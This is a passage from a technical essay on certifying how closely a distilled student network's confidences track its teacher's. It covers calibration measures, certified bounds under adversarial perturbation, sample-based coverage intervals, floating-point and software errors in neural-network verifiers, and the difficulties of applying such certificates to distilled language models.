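| 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.91 | Open |
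| 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 | Both below the threshold |

After deployment only the student runs, so it is more useful to bound the teacher's confidence from the student's. If the student's confidence is 0.96, the teacher's would have been at least 0.91. The hospital in the earlier example could raise the student's threshold by δ, from 0.90 to 0.95. For inputs in certified balls, the student would then handle a case alone only if the teacher would have done so too, though doctors would receive some extra cases. This works only if δ is below 0.10. With the bound of 0.145 above, the new threshold would be 1.045, which no confidence can reach.

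### A faithful student can be badly calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it correctly labels 70% of the images on which its top confidence is 0.70. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over all images.

Lamb and colleagues state, as a corollary of their framework, that a faithful student of a robust, well-calibrated teacher will also be well calibrated. This is false if calibration is measured by ECE. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups of images, and both networks choose the same labels, which are correct for every image in the first group and for 40% of the images in the second.

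| Group | Accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's confidence | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The teacher reports a confidence of 0.70 on every input and is right 70% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. The student's confidence is always within 0.01 of the teacher's, but its ECE is 0.31. The teacher is calibrated only because it gives both groups of inputs the same confidence, so its underconfidence on one group cancels its overconfidence on the other. The student gives slightly higher confidence to the less accurate group, so ECE measures the two groups separately and their errors no longer cancel.

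This can do harm, for example when a system accepts predictions without review if their confidence is 0.70 or more. The system accepts all of the teacher's predictions, of which 70% are correct, but accepts the student's predictions only for the second group, where 40% are correct.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case. One input always has label 0 and another always has label 1. A predictor that reports ½ for both is perfectly calibrated, but slightly lowering the first prediction and raising the second increases the ECE from 0 to almost ½.

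In practice, people estimate ECE by grouping confidences into bins, and the result can depend on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, the student's confidences of 0.69 and 0.71 fall on different sides of the boundary at 0.70, and the measured error is 0.31. With 15 equal bins, both fall in the bin from 0.667 to 0.733, and the measured error is 0.

The student's ECE does have a limit if the teacher is perfectly calibrated and both networks choose the same labels. Consider the images on which the teacher reports p. Their average accuracy is p, and the worst case is that a share p of them are certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong. The accuracy then differs from p by 2p(1 − p) on average, so

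student's ECE ≤ δ + average of 2p(1 − p)

This limit is 0.42 + δ for a teacher that always reports 0.70, and about 0.02 + δ for one that always reports 0.99. The corollary is nearly right for a calibrated teacher that is almost always certain, but it can fail badly for one that is often unsure.

### What the student does inherit

Part of the corollary still holds under distance from calibration, a measure that Błasiok and colleagues propose to avoid these jumps. They define it as the smallest average difference |f(x) − g(x)| between a predictor f and any perfectly calibrated predictor g. If the teacher is perfectly calibrated, it can serve as g. The student differs from the teacher by at most δ on average, so the student's distance from calibration is also at most δ, which is 0.01 in the two-group example.

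If the teacher's distance from calibration is η, the student's is at most η + δ. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states the general property that moving a predictor by ε changes its distance from calibration by at most ε. This distance is defined for yes/no labels. With more classes, we can apply it to one class at a time, asking whether the image belongs to that class, because δ limits the difference between student and teacher for every class.

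The distance is hard to measure because it depends on the inputs as well as the predictions and labels. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure based only on predictions and labels cannot approximate it to better than a quadratic factor, a limit that *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) also cites. One of their measures, the interval calibration error, is never below the true distance but can be as large as its square root, so a student at a distance of 0.01 could have an interval calibration error of 0.1.

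For anyone who must use bins, the recommended method is to shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the average measured error. With bins of width 0.1, a boundary falls between the student's 0.69 and 0.71 one time in five. The average measured error is then 0.062, and adding the bin width gives 0.162, a valid but loose upper limit on the actual distance, which is 0.01.

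The teacher's Brier score carries over to the student more directly than its ECE does. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the top confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If both networks choose the same labels, the square root of the student's score exceeds that of the teacher's by at most δ. In the example, the Brier score rises only from 0.210 to 0.216, while the ECE rises from 0 to 0.31. The Brier score already penalises the teacher for not telling the two groups apart.

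On unaltered test images, anyone can measure the average difference in confidence without a certificate by running both networks, and it will usually be well below the certified bound. The certificate is useful for altered images, where the student's confidence stays within δ of the teacher's, but the teacher itself may no longer be calibrated on those images.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, altered images within a radius of 2/255 to change an ImageNet classifier's confidences but not its predicted labels. Its accuracy therefore stayed the same, but its calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%. For an adversarially trained version, the error rose from 9.0% to 13.5%. The corollary would therefore need a teacher that is also calibrated on the altered images.

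### Certified calibration under attack

Emde and colleagues also developed certificates for the calibration of a single network. For each image, they start with a guarantee that the predicted label stays the same within a Euclidean ball around the image, and with bounds on the top confidence in that ball. Both come from randomized smoothing, so they hold with high probability.

Giving every correct prediction the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong one the highest yields the exact worst Brier score consistent with these ranges. A teacher's certificate of this kind extends to its student if both networks keep the same label throughout the ball and a certificate limits their confidence gap there to δ. The square root of the student's worst-case Brier score then exceeds the square root of the teacher's by at most δ.

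The worst ECE is harder to compute, because a change in confidence can move an image into another bin, where its error may cancel others or add to them. Emde and colleagues formulate this as a mixed-integer program that assigns each image to a bin, and solve it approximately. The solution may fall below the true maximum, so it is not a proven upper bound. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the estimated worst ECE was 0.109 at a Euclidean radius of 0.05 and 0.564 at a radius of 1. Fine-tuning on attacks that target calibration lowered the estimate at radius 1 to 0.471.

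A more recent method, from *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026), needs neither smoothing nor retraining. For each bin, it adds three numbers: the calibration error on unaltered images, a margin for sampling error, and an estimate of how much the confidence can change in the ball. That estimate is the radius multiplied by the slope of the confidence at the unaltered image, which is only a first-order approximation. It can fail, as it does for the example teacher at x = 0. Common software computes a slope of 0 there, so the estimated change is 0, although the confidence rises by 0.150 at x = ±1.

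The researchers tested the method on 11 medical image datasets by measuring how often the limit held under attack. With a ResNet-18 network, it held in 95 to 99% of bins on the eight datasets whose test images resembled the data used to compute the limit. On the other three, it held in only 23 to 57% of bins. The researchers describe the work as an exploratory first step.

### Inputs outside the certified balls

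Certificates on test images support only a statistical claim about unseen inputs, because a new photograph will almost never lie in a ball around a test image. One pixel that differs by more than the radius puts it outside. Certifying a new ball around the photograph requires the teacher, and anyone who has the teacher can instead run it on the photograph to get its exact confidences.

Suppose we choose a tolerance of 0.1 in advance and draw 500 images at random from the kind of data that the student will meet. The verifier proves a bound of at most 0.1 for 400 of them, a share of 0.80. The standard error is √(0.8 · 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

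0.80 ± 1.96 · 0.018, or 0.765 to 0.835

We can be 95% confident that the verifier would succeed on between 76.5% and 83.5% of new images from the same source. With 80 successes out of 100, the interval would be 72% to 88%.

This formula fails when every image passes, because the interval then has zero width. If the true pass rate were 99.4%, the chance of 500 passes in a row would be just under 5%. A perfect result on 500 images is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

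The 100 images without a proof may still have small gaps. If an attack finds a gap above 0.1 on 30 of them, the other 70 are undecided, and the share of the sample with a true gap of at most 0.1 is between 80% and 94%.

The interval is valid only if the 500 images were not used to train or choose the student. If someone certifies four students on the same images and keeps the best, that student's measured share will tend to be too high, and they need a fresh sample to certify it. The interval also doesn't apply if the data changes, for example because the images come from a new camera.

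Some everyday changes to an image also fall outside the certified ball. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 stays within a radius of 0.1, but moving a digit sideways by one pixel usually doesn't. At a sharp edge, where the pixel values go 0, 0, 1, 1, the shift changes a pixel by 1, which is ten times the radius. Blurring the edge by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours changes the values there by 1/3. Rotating the digit by a few degrees has a similar effect at its edges, though a person would hardly notice.

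### A bound near 1 does not prove disagreement

The two networks may behave almost identically even when a verifier returns a bound near 1. Lamb and colleagues measured "distillation agreement", the share of test images on which both networks choose the same label and an attack finds no altered version on which they disagree. On MNIST at a radius of 0.2, the faithful student's mean certified bound was 0.884, but its agreement with the teacher was 91.1%.

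On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 20/255, all four students had a mean certified bound of 1.000. Their agreement with the teacher ranged from 13% for the standard student to 43% for the faithful one. These percentages may be too high, because an attack can miss disagreements, but the students clearly differ in ways the certified bounds don't capture.

### Changes after certification

Engineers may change the student before deployment by storing its weights with fewer bits, fine-tuning it on new data or rescaling its temperature. Each change produces a different function, so the certificate's original proof no longer applies. Teuber and colleagues developed VeryDiff for networks that change after validation.

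Changing the temperature does not require rerunning the verifier. If the student's weights change, it may be enough to compare the new student with the old one. If the gap between the teacher and the old student is certified to be at most δ₁ on a ball, and the gap between the old and new students is at most δ₂ on the same ball, then the gap between the teacher and the new student is at most δ₁ + δ₂ there.

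This sum can be tighter than a new separate bound because difference bounds work best when two networks have similar weights, as the copy and the student do. If a tool such as QEBVerif or VeryDiff proves that no logit changes by more than 0.04, then no confidence changes by more than 0.02. A certificate of 0.05 for the original student then becomes one of 0.07 for the copy.

The certificate also assumes that both networks receive the same input x. This assumption fails if the device crops or compresses its images differently from the system that ran the teacher, even though neither network has changed.

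### Rounding errors

Rounding makes a network's output depend on the order of its operations. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once can all affect the order. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this. One of them classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly on a graphics processor in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed the same images one at a time.

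A verifier can round its calculations outward so that its bounds always contain the exact output of the idealised network. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds can still miss the output of the deployed network, which performs its additions in a different order. This also affects claims of floating-point soundness, such as the one made by the developers of the verifier PyRAT and reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, but they know of no method that is sound when the order of additions can vary.

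Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody designed to deceive. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, an exact verifier that uses Gurobi, the solver that Lamb and colleagues name. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that its label is stable. Changing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail.
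2. Find the image in the ball that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Add tiny random changes, staying in the ball, until rounding errors in the network push it over to another label.

They found images that the network misclassified even though the verifier had claimed that none existed.

Small numerical errors matter less for a bound on the confidence gap than for a proof about a label. They can invalidate a label proof that succeeds by a tiny margin, but they would only change a gap bound of 0.05 to something like 0.05001. Jia and Rinard allowed for errors of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the verifier's output. For an honestly trained student of similar size, adding 0.001 to the certified bound would probably be ample, though it would not prove that the bound holds.

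No such margin is safe for a network from an untrusted source, because its builder can make rounding errors affect the output as much as they like. Jia and Rinard built a network that misled CROWN in this way. Szász and colleagues suggest that a practically sound verifier would have to assume a deployment environment with a fixed order of operations, and then follow the same order, precision and rounding rules. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

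### Errors in the verifier

A programming error can make a theoretically sound bound wrong. In the 2023 verification competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the organisers later traced these results to a problem with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

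The competition still has this weakness. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers generally don't know the true answers in advance. They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, but a false proof incurs no penalty if nobody finds a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with known answers. They trained networks to misclassify chosen altered images by a small margin, and used adversarial training to make the networks resist attacks elsewhere in the ball. They then discarded the planted images that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must contain an error. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

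To test a certified bound on the confidence gap, a tester could train a student to differ from its teacher by a known amount on one hidden image, then check that the bound is at least that large. A simpler test is to compare the certified and attack bounds in ordinary results, since an attack bound above the certified bound on any image proves that something is wrong. Lamb and colleagues print both bounds for three CIFAR-10 images and four students, and the attack bound is lower in all 12 pairs. The closest pair is 0.405 and 0.431, for the RSLAD student. This test would miss an error that lowers a loose certified bound but leaves it above the attack bound.

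Some verifiers also output a proof that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier. Zhou and colleagues note that this approach is specific to a particular verifier and can't be used to test most others.

### Distilled language models

Lamb and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Their softmax bounds and the subtraction step would work for any two networks that end in a softmax over the same classes, including a text classifier such as TinyBERT and its teacher. The library behind α,β-CROWN also supports transformers, the architecture that TinyBERT and its teacher use.

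The input ball is harder to apply to language models. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an embedding. A small ball around one embedding may contain no other token's embedding, in which case a certificate for the ball covers no other sentence. The teacher and student also receive the same sentence but usually have different embeddings for the same token, so there is usually no single vector x to alter for both.

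A more useful region would be a set of allowed word changes. If each of ten words can stay the same or become one of five synonyms, there are 6¹⁰ sentences, about 60 million. Separate bounding could cover all of them. For each network, we would take a box around the embeddings of the allowed words at each position, bound the confidences over these boxes, and subtract. The resulting bound would be sound but probably loose, because the boxes contain many vectors that correspond to no word. Difference bounds would be harder to use, because the difference between the two networks' inputs would no longer start at 0.

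When models generate text, a small confidence gap may not mean that the student behaves like its teacher. The models choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so they can spread their confidence over many tokens. Suppose the teacher gives a confidence of 0.01 to each of 100 tokens, and the student gives 0.01 to each of 100 others. Their confidences in any token differ by at most 0.01, but they never choose the same next token.

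A better measure here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. In this example it is 1. If the distance is at most d at every step, whatever the text so far, then the distance between the two models' distributions over texts of n tokens is at most n·d. With d = 0.01, this bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at 100 tokens, so it guarantees nothing for texts of that length or longer.

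Size is a further obstacle. BERT has almost 30 times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 classifier in the 2025 competition.
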